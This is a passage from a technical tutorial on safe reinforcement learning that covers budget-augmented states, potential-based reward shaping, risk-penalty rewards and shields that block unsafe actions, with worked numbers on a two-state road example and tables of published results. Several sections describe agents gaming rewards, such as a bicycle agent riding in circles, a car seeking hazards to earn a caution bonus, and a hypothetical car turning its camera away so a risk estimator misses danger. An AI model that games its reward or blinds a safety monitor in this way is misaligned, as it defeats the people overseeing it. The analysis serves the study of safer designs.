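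An earlier version, Jiang, Mai and colleagues' *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), gives a similar bound for keeping the *probability* of overspending below α. The slack in the formula becomes α times the limit, so the example needs a penalty of 25 for α = 0.05. With other versions of the penalty, training exactly solves a problem that limits either the probability of overspending or the average size of the excess. But that limit depends on λ, and the designer doesn't know its value beforehand.

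In a grid world with pits and a cost limit of 2, both of their algorithms met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. A rival method had a higher return but incurred over twice the permitted cost. On two navigation tasks with a limit of 15, one of their algorithms had the highest return among the methods that complied. That algorithm also restricts the agent to actions whose predicted total cost fits within the limit, so its success is not due to the reward alone. The other algorithm relies only on the penalties, so its success in the grid world is better evidence that they work.

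### A price that rises with the overspend

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, return to tasks that never end. Their extra variable z starts at zero, rises when the agent exceeds its allowance and falls when it stays below. The reward for a step that changes z to z′ is

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

Here Φ is zero when the overspend z is negative, grows with the square of z up to a width W, and then grows linearly with slope Λ. If W is 100 and Λ is 4, raising z by one unit adds no penalty at z = −10, about 2 at z = 50, and 4 at z = 200. Since the penalty per unit never exceeds Λ, no single step can have an enormous penalty. Over the whole run, all but the last value of Φ cancel, so the agent's total is its ordinary reward minus Φ at the final z.

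This has much the same effect as a multiplier that rises with violations, but the reward function stays fixed while the agent learns. With high probability, both the total constraint violation and the reward lost compared with the best policy grow only as the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. A run four times as long has about twice the total violation, or half as much per step. The theorem requires a finite set of states, known rewards and costs, and a known margin by which some policy can stay below the limit.

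The test was small, with 10 runs of 32,000 steps on a chain of states where the most rewarding policy breaks the limit. The method lost less reward than an earlier multiplier method by Yu and others, and it exceeded the limit by less. Two other methods exceeded the limit at a steady rate throughout.

### What the extra memory costs

Every value of the added variable creates another version of each original state, and the agent must learn what to do in all of them. Dividing a budget into ten levels makes ten versions of each state, and three such budgets make a thousand. In the method of Yu, Bae and Lee, z can take about 23 million values in a run of 32,000 steps, and a run four times as long takes 32 times as much computing. But simple arithmetic determines how z changes, so the agent does not have to learn that. A neural network can also generalize between similar budgets, though none of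 these guarantees covers its errors.

The running total of cost must also stay accurate after training. A robot can drive with an ordinary trained policy without measuring cost, but if the policy depends on the remaining budget, the robot must keep measuring it. If its sensors miss half of its time in the hazard, a robot with a budget of 5 seconds can spend 10 seconds there before its recorded total reaches the limit.

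Seconds in a danger zone, hours at the wheel, and crashes are all easy to count, but a budget that counts only crashes stays full until the first crash happens. To prevent crashes, a designer has to deduct from the budget for exposure, such as each second spent too close to another car, and decide how dangerous each kind of exposure is.

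## Shaping rewards and rewards that switch with risk

The methods so far penalise danger. A designer could instead reward careful behaviour, for example by giving the car on the two-state road a bonus b each time it slows in Hazard. At p = 0.01 and with no penalties, a bonus above about 0.82 makes slowing the better choice.

Now suppose the car has one more action in Clear, a turn into a busy street, which earns 1 and always leads to Hazard. If the car ignores the turn and drives normally, the value of Clear is

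V(Clear) = (2.09 + 0.09b)/0.109

If it takes the turn every time, the value is

V(Clear) = (1.9 + 0.9b)/0.19

Without a bonus, normal driving is worth 19.17 and turning is worth 10, so the car has no reason to turn. The two are equal at a bonus of about 2.35, and above that the best policy is to enter Hazard deliberately to collect the bonus for being careful there. With a bonus of 3, turning is worth 24.2 and normal driving 21.7. The car then spends every second step in Hazard instead of one in eleven, and its return under the original rewards falls from 19.17 to 10.

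The penalty for going, applied only in Hazard, had no such upper limit. A bonus for slowing and an equal penalty for going create the same reward gap between the two actions, but the bonus also raises the value of being in Hazard.

In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, 2016). *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids the repetition but can still change which route is best.

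### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the trap. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent the discounted change at every step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is 0 in Clear and −5 in Hazard, the shaping reward is −4.5 for entering Hazard, 5 for leaving it, and 0 for staying in Clear. If the car turns into the busy street and comes back, its discounted shaping rewards sum to −4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0, so it no longer gains from the detour.

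The proof for longer routes adds up the shaping rewards with their discounts. For three steps,

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In the sum of discounted shaping rewards, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps the sum is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). Every policy that starts in s₀ receives this same amount, so shaping cannot change which policy is best.

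*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common overstatement that a loop never earns shaping reward. Starting from Hazard, one loop earns a discounted shaping reward of 5 − 0.9 × 4.5 = 0.95. But a car that repeats the loop forever collects a discounted total of 5, the same as a car that leaves Hazard once and stays in Clear.

Klassen's slides give a second proof. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for the original problem turns it into the Bellman equation for the shaped one, so that

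shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The shaped reward lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the actions keep their ranking. This shift is the same for every policy, including the optimal one, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make the best policy worse in some environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular environment. On the road, for example, a small bonus for slowing does no harm when p is 0.1, because the car slows anyway.

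In tasks that end, the potential of every final state must be zero. Suppose the designer gives the crash a potential of −100. A crash then yields 90 less reward than a safe return to Clear, which at p = 0.01 is enough to make the car slow down. The potential acts as an outcome penalty here only because the episode stops. If the car instead stayed in the crashed state forever, it would receive a shaping reward of 10 at every step. Discounted to the moment of the crash, these rewards would total exactly 90 and cancel the penalty.

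### What shaping can and cannot do for safety

With the potentials of 0 and −5, and a potential of zero for a crash, the car earns a shaping reward of 5 for leaving Hazard, whether it slows, goes or crashes. At p = 0.01 the best policy is to go, with or without shaping. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged for any potential. This is useful when the objective is already safe, but it also means that shaping cannot make an unsafe objective safe.

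Shaping can change how fast the agent learns. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. At p = 0.1, these values are 19.17 for Clear and 18.26 for Hazard. With this potential, the best action in each state has an expected immediate shaped reward of zero, while slowing in Clear has −1 and going in Hazard has −0.73. The agent no longer has to trace consequences through later steps to find the best action.

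The −0.73 is an average of +1 on the nine attempts in ten that go well and about −16.3 on the one that ends in a crash. An agent that has not yet crashed has received only the +1, so shaping does little to prevent harm that is too rare to learn from.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that shaping has the same effect on learning as a change to the initial action values. If one agent receives the shaping reward and starts with all its action values at zero, and a second receives no shaping but starts with each action value equal to the state's potential, both make the same corrections given the same experience. When the car slows in Hazard and reaches Clear, the first agent's error is 1 + 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 6. The second agent's value starts at −5 in Hazard, so its error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − (−5) = 6. Within a state, the two agents' values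 always differ by the same amount for every action, so both agents choose alike under the usual rules for choosing actions.

The proof covers agents that store action values in a table. For these agents, shaping amounts to an initial estimate of those values, which experience eventually overrides. A low initial estimate for Hazard may make the car safer early in training by keeping it out of the busy street. But it can't favour slowing over going once the car is in Hazard, because the estimate is the same for both actions.

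A poor guess can also be costly. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, even though the best policy stays the same. Experiments with neural networks are mixed too:

- On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found only marginal gains in speed over ordinary shaping, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale.
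- In *RECREG* (2026), one form of potential-based shaping made one safe learning method slightly unstable and drove another to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. A second form of shaping improved both methods.
- Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to every potential changed how well shaping worked, although in theory this makes no difference.

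The potential may change during training, for example when it comes from a learned model. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potentials. When the potential changes, each step must use the potential of s from when the agent left s and the potential of s′ from when it arrived at s′. Bahrpeyma warns that the proof no longer holds if an algorithm later rescores stored experience and updates only the potential of s′.

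### A reward for agreeing with a recovery policy

A risk estimator is a learned function that predicts how likely a state or action is to lead to harm. If its output were used as a potential for reward shaping, its errors would only slow training. Several methods instead use it to change the objective so that dangerous behaviour is no longer optimal, which also makes the estimator's errors part of the objective.

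Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train in three stages. A random policy first explores, and a network learns from its mishaps to estimate the risk of each action. A recovery policy then learns to minimize that risk. In the last stage a task policy learns the actual job, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the estimated risk of the proposed action exceeds a threshold d. The task policy also receives an auxiliary reward,

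α × f(risk) × (a · a_rec)

where a is the action it proposed and a_rec the one the recovery policy would take. The dot product is positive when the two point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. The gate f is near zero at low risk and rises towards one. The scale α sets how much agreement matters.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a robot navigating among obstacles, using a standard learning algorithm called SAC throughout. After training they switched the recovery policy off, to see what the task policy had learned by itself. The averages over 10 runs were:

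| Training method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| With recovery policy | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| With recovery policy and auxiliary reward, sigmoid gate | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| With recovery policy and auxiliary reward, Gaussian gate | 22.6 | 5.8 |

The auxiliary reward cut cost by 46 or 28 percent, depending on the gate, and reduced reward by about 5 percent. The benefit during training was smaller. The ratio of average reward to average cost rose from 2.56 to about 2.67, but the sigmoid gate did worse than no auxiliary reward on a second measure, which compares the peaks of reward and cost.

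The formula has the same weakness as the bonus for slowing in Hazard, since the agent can earn the auxiliary reward only where risk is high. Wang and colleagues prove that as α grows without limit, the best action at high risk becomes the recovery action, but the proof considers one step at a time. On the two-state road, with slowing as the recovery action, any auxiliary reward above 2.35 would lead a car that plans ahead to enter the busy street. The low costs in the table suggest that the robots did not seek out risk to earn the reward. A safer design would subtract the largest possible value of the dot product, so that full agreement earns zero and anything less earns a negative reward.

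### A penalty in proportion to predicted risk

Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, subtract the predicted risk from every reward:

r − λ × p(s, a)

Here p(s, a) is the estimated probability that action a in state s leads to an unsafe state. In the road example, if the estimate for going in Hazard is an accurate 0.01 and λ is 100, the agent receives a penalty of 1 every time it goes, instead of a rare penalty of 100 when it crashes.

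An ordinary classifier is hard to train to estimate p because nobody can confidently label an action as one that will never lead to harm. Zhang and Guo's classifier instead compares actions from failed episodes with actions from all experience. Its output F lies between 0 and 0.5, and the risk is F/(1 − F), so an output of 0.2 means a risk of 25 percent.

To choose λ, they assume that risk rises in a straight line from p₀ at the start of a failing episode to 1 at the failure, H steps later. It then passes a threshold η after about T = H × (η − p₀)/(1 − p₀) steps, rounded down. They require even the most rewarding failing episode to be worth less than the least rewarding safe one of the same length, which gives

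λ > (1 − γ^H)(r_max − r_min) / [ηγ^T(1 − γ^(H−T))]

The road's rewards range from 1 to 2. With γ = 0.9, p₀ = 0 and the paper's threshold of 0.9, λ must exceed 18.7 if failure takes 10 steps and 67.5 if it takes 30. The algorithm raises λ whenever a new failure increases this bound.

The bound can fail when rewards are negative, because it doesn't account for anything after step H. Subtracting 20 from every reward on the road leaves the bound at 18.7, since it depends only on the range of rewards. With λ = 18.7, the agent gets a higher return by crashing after ten fast steps (about −162) than by driving safely forever (at most −180).

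The experiments used the same four simulated robots as Thomas and colleagues, and compared the risk penalty with their model-based method and two methods that use multipliers. Over three runs of a million steps, the risk penalty did slightly worse than the method of Thomas and colleagues on two robots and better on the other two. Both methods earned much more reward than the multiplier methods, with far fewer falls. Zhang and Guo show these results only as curves. Their method also stops any training episode whose predicted risk passes 0.9, so the results are not due to the penalty alone.

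### A reward multiplied by the remaining safety margin

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, multiply the reward instead of subtracting from it. The weight depends on C, the cost so far in the episode plus a prediction of the cost still to come:

weight = [b^d/(b^d − 1)] × (1 − b^(C − d))

where d is the limit and b is now a constant above 1, which sets how sharply the weight falls. With their settings of b = 3 and d = 25, the weight is 1 at zero cost and still 0.996 at a cost of 20. It is 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. An agent well inside its limit therefore pursues the task almost undisturbed, and one that expects to exceed the limit loses by earning reward.

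That last step assumes positive rewards. If a robot loses 1 for moving away from its goal, a weight of −8 turns the loss into a gain of 8, and the incentive to move away grows the further the robot goes over budget. Adding a constant to make all rewards positive would avoid this, but in tasks that can end early it would also change how much the agent gains by staying alive.

The tests covered six Safety Gym tasks, with three runs of 10 million steps each. The baselines were PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety term; PPO with a multiplier; Constrained Policy Optimization; and CPQ, which stops updating its reward estimates in potentially unsafe situations. The new method kept its average cost very close to the limit of 25. PPO with a multiplier and CPQ also roughly met the limit but got lower rewards than the new method on every task. Plain PPO and Constrained Policy Optimization far exceeded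 the limit, sometimes with higher rewards. The paper again reports results as curves, without a table. Larger values of b enforced the limit more firmly but led to slightly lower rewards.

### Estimates where data are scarce

A risk estimator needs examples of harm, but a careful agent produces few. Zhang and Guo found that their 2022 method needed more unsafe examples early in training on the two robots where it underperformed. The classifier has no data on actions the agent has never tried, so its output for them is only extrapolation.

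The data used to learn a risk estimate also affects how well it works. Wang and colleagues compared three estimates. The one learned from random exploration gave higher reward and lower cost than the distance to the nearest obstacle, and that distance did better than an estimate learned while training the recovery policy. This last estimate was uneven around obstacles, perhaps because a policy that avoids them gathers little evidence about them. But an estimate learned from random behaviour measures how dangerous a place is for an agent acting at random, so it would be very high on a narrow road that a competent driver handles easily.

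Erring toward caution can also spoil training. In *Safety Modulation*, early cost predictions are unreliable and may penalize the agent too much, so the method lowers its limit from 50 to 25 over the first 50 rounds of training. Without this schedule, the agent sometimes failed to learn the harder of two test tasks.

Another safeguard in the same method pushes the cost estimate down, which is the dangerous direction. The training objective adds 0.1 times the square of the predicted cost to discourage overestimates. A network that fits this objective exactly predicts its target divided by 1.1. Because the target includes the next step's prediction, the shrinkage compounds, and the effective discount factor for costs falls from 0.99 to 0.9. The prediction then covers about 10 future steps instead of 100.

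A robot that incurs a cost of 0.05 per step accumulates twice the limit over an episode of 1,000 steps. Its discounted future cost is about 5, but the shrunken prediction is about 0.45. The weight on its reward therefore stays positive for roughly the first 490 steps, by which time the robot has nearly reached the limit. In the experiments, removing the extra term made training slower and less steady, so the term was useful despite this bias.

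### Hovering at the threshold

Wang and colleagues observed robots getting stuck at the edge of the zone where the recovery policy takes over. When an obstacle stood between the robot and its target, the task policy repeatedly drove the robot into the zone and the recovery policy drove it back out, even after both policies had finished training. The auxiliary reward is meant to prevent this by teaching the task policy to turn away by itself.

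For that to work, the task policy must receive some of the reward before the risk reaches the threshold d, which a smooth gate makes possible. The Gaussian gate is 1 above d and exp(−(risk − d)²/σ²) below it. With d = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the gate is 0.37 at a risk of 0.4 and 0.02 at 0.3.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, smooth the edge of a cost limit in a similar way. They argue that penalties which start only after a violation make learning abrupt and unstable. If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, their penalty is x above the limit and

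α(exp(x/α) − 1)

below it, where α sets the most that extra safety can earn. With α = 1, an agent half a unit inside the limit receives a credit of 0.39, and one three units inside receives 0.95. The credit never reaches 1. This matters because a credit that kept growing could outweigh the task, as in their example of a robot that walks so far around a pond that it never reaches the rock on the other side.

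The smooth penalty reduces reward somewhat because it still gives credit for keeping cost further below the limit. If each unit of cost adds a constant amount to the return and the penalty's weight is twice that amount, the best policy with α = 1 stops about 0.7 units short of the limit. Hazra and colleagues nevertheless state that their method solves the original constrained problem when the weight is large enough. A second theorem in their paper allows for an error of this kind and bounds it.

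Even with smoothing, the agent still has an incentive to approach the risk limit when riskier behavior earns more reward. In *Safety Modulation*, the weight falls so steeply near the limit that the agent gains by getting very close to it. Among situations that the estimator rates just below the threshold, the agent will also tend to prefer those whose risk is underestimated, because they offer more reward for the same estimated risk.

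### Agents that can influence the estimate

An agent affects a learned estimate by choosing where it goes. In Zhang and Guo's 2022 method, episodes stop when the predicted risk passes 0.9. If that prediction is a false alarm, the agent never continues far enough to disprove it. Wang and colleagues freeze their estimator before the task begins, so the task policy cannot distort it, but new evidence cannot correct it either.

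*Safety Modulation* deliberately trains the policy to lower the predicted cost, which depends on what the agent will do next, as well as to earn reward. Without this adjustment, reward rose substantially more slowly. The policy can legitimately lower the prediction by planning to drive carefully, but the adjustment also favours actions whose cost the network underestimates. Because the network keeps learning, it can correct these errors after the agent takes those actions and incurs their cost, which is acceptable in a simulator but less so on a street.

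None of the three methods was tested with an agent that could interfere with the estimator's inputs. Suppose that on the two-state road the estimator relies on a camera, and the car can point it away from a hazard. The reward includes a risk penalty for going, which applies only when the estimated risk is high. At p = 0.01, going without the risk penalty is worth about 0.83 more than slowing, so the car would give up as much as 0.83 points per hazard to turn the camera away. Raising the risk penalty doesn't help, because the car never incurs it. A crash penalty above 83 removes the incentive, because turning the camera away doesn't prevent the crash.

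## Shields: blocking unsafe actions, and what reward to give for them

With rewards and multipliers alone, an agent learns to avoid harm only through experience, which on the two-state road means crashes. If the car has to be safe from its first day of training, it needs something other than the reward to stop unsafe actions, such as a shield, which blocks or replaces them before the agent carries them out. On the road, when the agent proposes "go" in Hazard, the shield replaces it with "slow".

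*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents with and without a shield in a simulated world with lava. Over five runs, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Agents with shields set to risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 had only a few accidents and earned high rewards early.

### From a model of the danger to a set of allowed actions

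In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety rule and an abstraction. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The abstraction is a simplified model, without probabilities, of what can follow each action.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water leaves at up to 1 litre per second and enters at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. For closing the valve, the last rule is

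G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

where G means "always" and X means "at the next step". If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds.

The rule and the abstraction define a game. At each turn the environment chooses how the water level changes, within the stated limits, and the controller chooses a valve setting. The controller loses if it ever breaks the rule. Solving the game means finding the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing whatever the environment does. In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to keep the system in this region.

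The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring it to 100. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield must track how long the valve has kept its setting, so Alshiekh and colleagues give the agent the shield's state as an extra input.

On the two-state road, the abstraction needs to record only that going in Hazard can lead to a crash, so the designer doesn't have to find p, which was the hardest part of setting a penalty. But the shield blocks going in Hazard when p = 0.000001, just as it does when p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, the best policy without a shield goes in both states and is worth 19.85 from Clear, while the best shielded policy is worth 19.17.

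### Allowing some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a model with probabilities instead. A model checker, a program that calculates exact properties of such models, finds the lowest probability of harm that the agent can still achieve after each action. The shield allows an action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in that state

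A δ of 1 allows only the safest actions, and a δ of 0 allows everything. Suppose slowing in Hazard has a crash risk of 0.001 and going has a risk of 0.01. With one-step lookahead, the shield allows going only if δ is 0.1 or less. If slowing has no risk, as on the original road, any δ above zero blocks going.

Jansen and colleagues tested this on the video game Pac-Man, with a shield that looked ten steps ahead. Over 300 training episodes on a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84 percent of games with the shield and 4 percent without it. The shielded agent won 40 percent with two ghosts and only 7 percent with three, because ghosts can take more than ten steps to surround the player, which is beyond the shield's range. On the largest maze, with four ghosts, neither agent won a game, but the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340. Computing that shield took about six hours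 on one processor core.

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole journey. With δ at 0.1, the car may go in every hazard, and over about nine hazards its chance of crashing is roughly 9 percent. A series of permitted actions would therefore exceed a 5 percent limit for the journey. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can guarantee such a limit for every policy without interfering with some policies that already meet it.

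A small example is enough for the proof. Suppose a junction sends the car left or right with equal probability, each side offers a safe action and one that always crashes, and the crash probability must not exceed 0.5. A driver who chooses the crashing action on only one side meets the limit, but one who chooses it on both sides always crashes. When the car is on the left and the driver is about to choose the crashing action, the shield cannot distinguish a driver who does this only on the left from one who does it on both sides, because its only information is the route taken.

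A shield based on the worst case for the other route is safe, but in experiments by Heck and colleagues it allowed the same actions as a zero-risk shield. A shield based on the best case blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Heck and colleagues' compromise records permitted histories and actions. It keeps the safety guarantee and allows more actions as the record grows, but it can need a very large record.

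A gentler shield makes risky actions less likely without blocking them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the car goes in half of all hazards, and stopping is always safe. If p, the probability that going causes harm, is 0.5, the shield reduces how often the car goes from half of hazards to a third. If p is 0.01, the reduction is only from 50 to 49.7 percent, so the method does little against rare harm.

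### The nearest safe action

A shield can list the allowed actions when there are only a few, but not when they vary continuously, as steering and braking do. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes three designs. Masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for some safe one, such as an emergency manoeuvre. Projection swaps it for the closest safe action.

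A common way to define the safe actions for projection is a control barrier function. This is a function B of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. In a common form for systems that move in steps, an action is allowed if

B(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × B(present state)

with α between 0 and 1. The car may therefore use up only a fraction α of its remaining margin at each step. Suppose it must stay 5 metres from a parked lorry, the gap is 20 metres and α is 0.2. The margin is 15 metres and must still be at least 12 after the next step, so the car may advance 3 metres. If the agent proposes 5, the filter (the usual name for a shield of this kind) changes it to 3. At the next step the limit is 2.4 metres, and the car slows smoothly as it gets closer.

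This example assumes that the car can choose its speed freely at each step. A real car needs room to brake, so B must also depend on speed, or the car could reach a state where the filter allows no action. Finding a suitable B requires knowing how the system moves. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) learns an approximate B for robots. Its filter searches for the closest action that is safe according to the learned B, and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none.

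Krasowski and colleagues compared the three designs on balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor. All three were safe, and simple replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms, so staying close to the agent's proposed action is not always best for learning.

### Which action gets the reward

When the shield turns "go" into "slow", the car receives a reward of 1 and returns to Clear. The designer must decide which action the learning algorithm credits with this result, and whether to charge the agent for the intervention. For an agent that keeps its action values in a table, the choices lead to these values in Hazard:

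| Rule for a blocked "go" | Value of go | Value of slow |
|---|---|---|
| Credit "go" with the result | 18.26 | 18.26 |
| Credit "slow" with the result | stays at its starting value | 18.26 |
| Credit "go", minus a charge of 1 | 17.26 | 18.26 |

Under the first rule, the agent has no reason to prefer slowing, because proposing to go and proposing to slow have the same effect in Hazard. If the designer then removes the shield, the agent may go in Hazard. This is especially likely with a neural network, which may generalize from Clear, where going is worth a point more than slowing. At p = 0.5, a car that goes in every hazard crashes in half of them, and its return from Clear falls from 19.17 to 14.6. The agent can still learn to slow down, but only by having crashes that the shield had delayed.

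If the learner credits "slow" whenever the shield blocks going, the car is safe after the shield is removed only if the value of going started low. A car that starts with every value at zero learns to slow. Starting values are often set high to encourage exploration, but if they start at 20, the value of going stays at 20 however often the shield blocks it. The algorithm may also limit which action can be credited. As *Safety Filtering While Training* explains, methods that learn only from the current policy's own actions must record the proposed action, while methods that can learn from another policy's data may record the corrected one.

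Any charge above zero solves the problem, because a blocked "go" earns no more than "slow" and the car gives up nothing by choosing "slow". Without a shield, the charge had to exceed 0.83 at p = 0.01. After the designer removes both the shield and the charge, the car will keep choosing "slow" only while its policy stays fixed. If it keeps learning at p = 0.01, it will find that "go" earns more reward and start choosing it.

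The penalty for a blocked action can be too large if the shield makes mistakes. If the shield also stops the car from going in a random tenth of clear stretches, a penalty above 9 makes the car slow down everywhere.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider both penalizing the blocked action and giving it the ordinary reward, and conclude that the shield must stay on in either case. A penalty does not guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions. Penalties also hurt performance in one of their grid worlds, where an agent could rank three actions and the shield carried out the first safe one. Only the agent that did this without penalties found the best path.

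If the shield stays on after training, the agent doesn't need to learn to avoid unsafe proposals. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that is optimal with a perfect filter in place earns the same return as the best policy that never fails, provided the same filter is used after training. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can remain safe. In the road example, that return is 19.17, whatever the agent proposes in Hazard.

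Adding a filter only after training is more likely to hurt performance. A car trained without one might choose a route full of hazards because it learned to drive through them quickly, and the filter would then slow it to a crawl. It may also repeatedly choose actions that the filter has to correct, which engineers call chattering. In a test with a real drone, *Safety Filtering While Training* found that a controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on. A controller trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and accurately.

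### A filter in the environment or in the policy

With projection, the designer can also choose whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. When the filter is part of the environment, the agent proposes an action, sees what happens and has to learn the filter's effect from experience. When the filter is the last layer of the policy network, training calculates how a change in the proposed action changes the filtered action.

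Both have a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing, in which the filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one. In the lorry example, proposals to advance 4, 5 or 9 metres all become 3 metres and earn the same reward. Suppose the best move is 2 metres and the agent proposes 5. Lowering the proposal to 4.9 does not change the reward, so the agent gets no signal to keep lowering it.

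When the filter is in the environment, an accurate critic, the network that estimates action values, gives every proposed distance above 3 the same value, so it provides no learning signal for changing the distance. When the filter is in the policy, the signal is also zero because small changes to a proposal above 3 do not change the filtered action. The signal disappears only in the direction in which the filter pushes the action back. If the action also includes steering and the limit applies only to distance, the policy still receives a learning signal for steering.

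Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. For some algorithms with randomized policies, including A2C, the training updates are also identical. The updates differ for algorithms whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, such as TD3. With these algorithms, aliasing makes the slope exactly zero when the filter is in the policy, while in the other arrangement the critic's errors can leave a slope for the agent to follow. The theory therefore predicts that aliasing does more damage when the filter is in the policy.

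The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward,

w × (proposed action − safe action)²

With w = 1, proposing 5 metres instead of the allowed 3 reduces the reward by 4, and proposing 4 reduces it by 1, so the agent again has a reason to lower its proposal. A reward penalty cannot fix the zero gradient in the policy version, but designers can add the same squared distance directly to the training loss. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties. According to their analysis, the direct term can only bring proposals to the edge of the safe set, while the second critic can also move them inside it.

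They tested these methods on balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, steering a robot past obstacles and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each method had seven training runs and four settings of w. The table gives average test returns for TD3, with the best setting of w for each remedy (closer to zero is better):

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With better remedy |
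|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, the filter in the policy did much worse than the filter in the environment on three of the four tasks, as the theory predicts. With a remedy, it did as well or better. This comparison somewhat favors the filter in the policy, because the last column shows the best of eight results (two remedies with four settings each), while the penalty column shows the best of four. The filter in the policy also took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long to train.

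On the quadrotor, the penalty worked as intended, reducing the average number of interventions from 194 to 46 at w = 2, and the return improved. In the other tasks, the effect depended heavily on the size of the penalty. With A2C on the pendulum, the return rose from −177 without a penalty to −25 at w = 0.5, then fell to −156 at w = 2. With A2C on the obstacle task, a penalty of w = 1 lowered the return from −19 to −50 and raised the number of interventions from 57 to 100. Markgraf and colleagues point out that it is hard to weigh safety against the task when the best path runs close to obstacles, but that does not explain why interventions increased.

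Krasowski and colleagues found that an intervention penalty improved training on their two balancing tasks, which agrees with the quadrotor result. In balancing, the safest state is also the goal, so the penalty and the task reward encourage the same behaviour. The evidence for a penalty is weaker for tasks that lead the agent towards the edge of the safe set, as driving often does. While the shield stays on, the penalty is a setting to tune for better learning, and zero is a reasonable starting value.

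### Missing models, excessive caution and faulty sensors

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable, because without some model nobody can say which actions are unsafe in which states. The model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety. For Pac-Man, for example, Jansen and colleagues ignored which dots the player had eaten, and this reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹².

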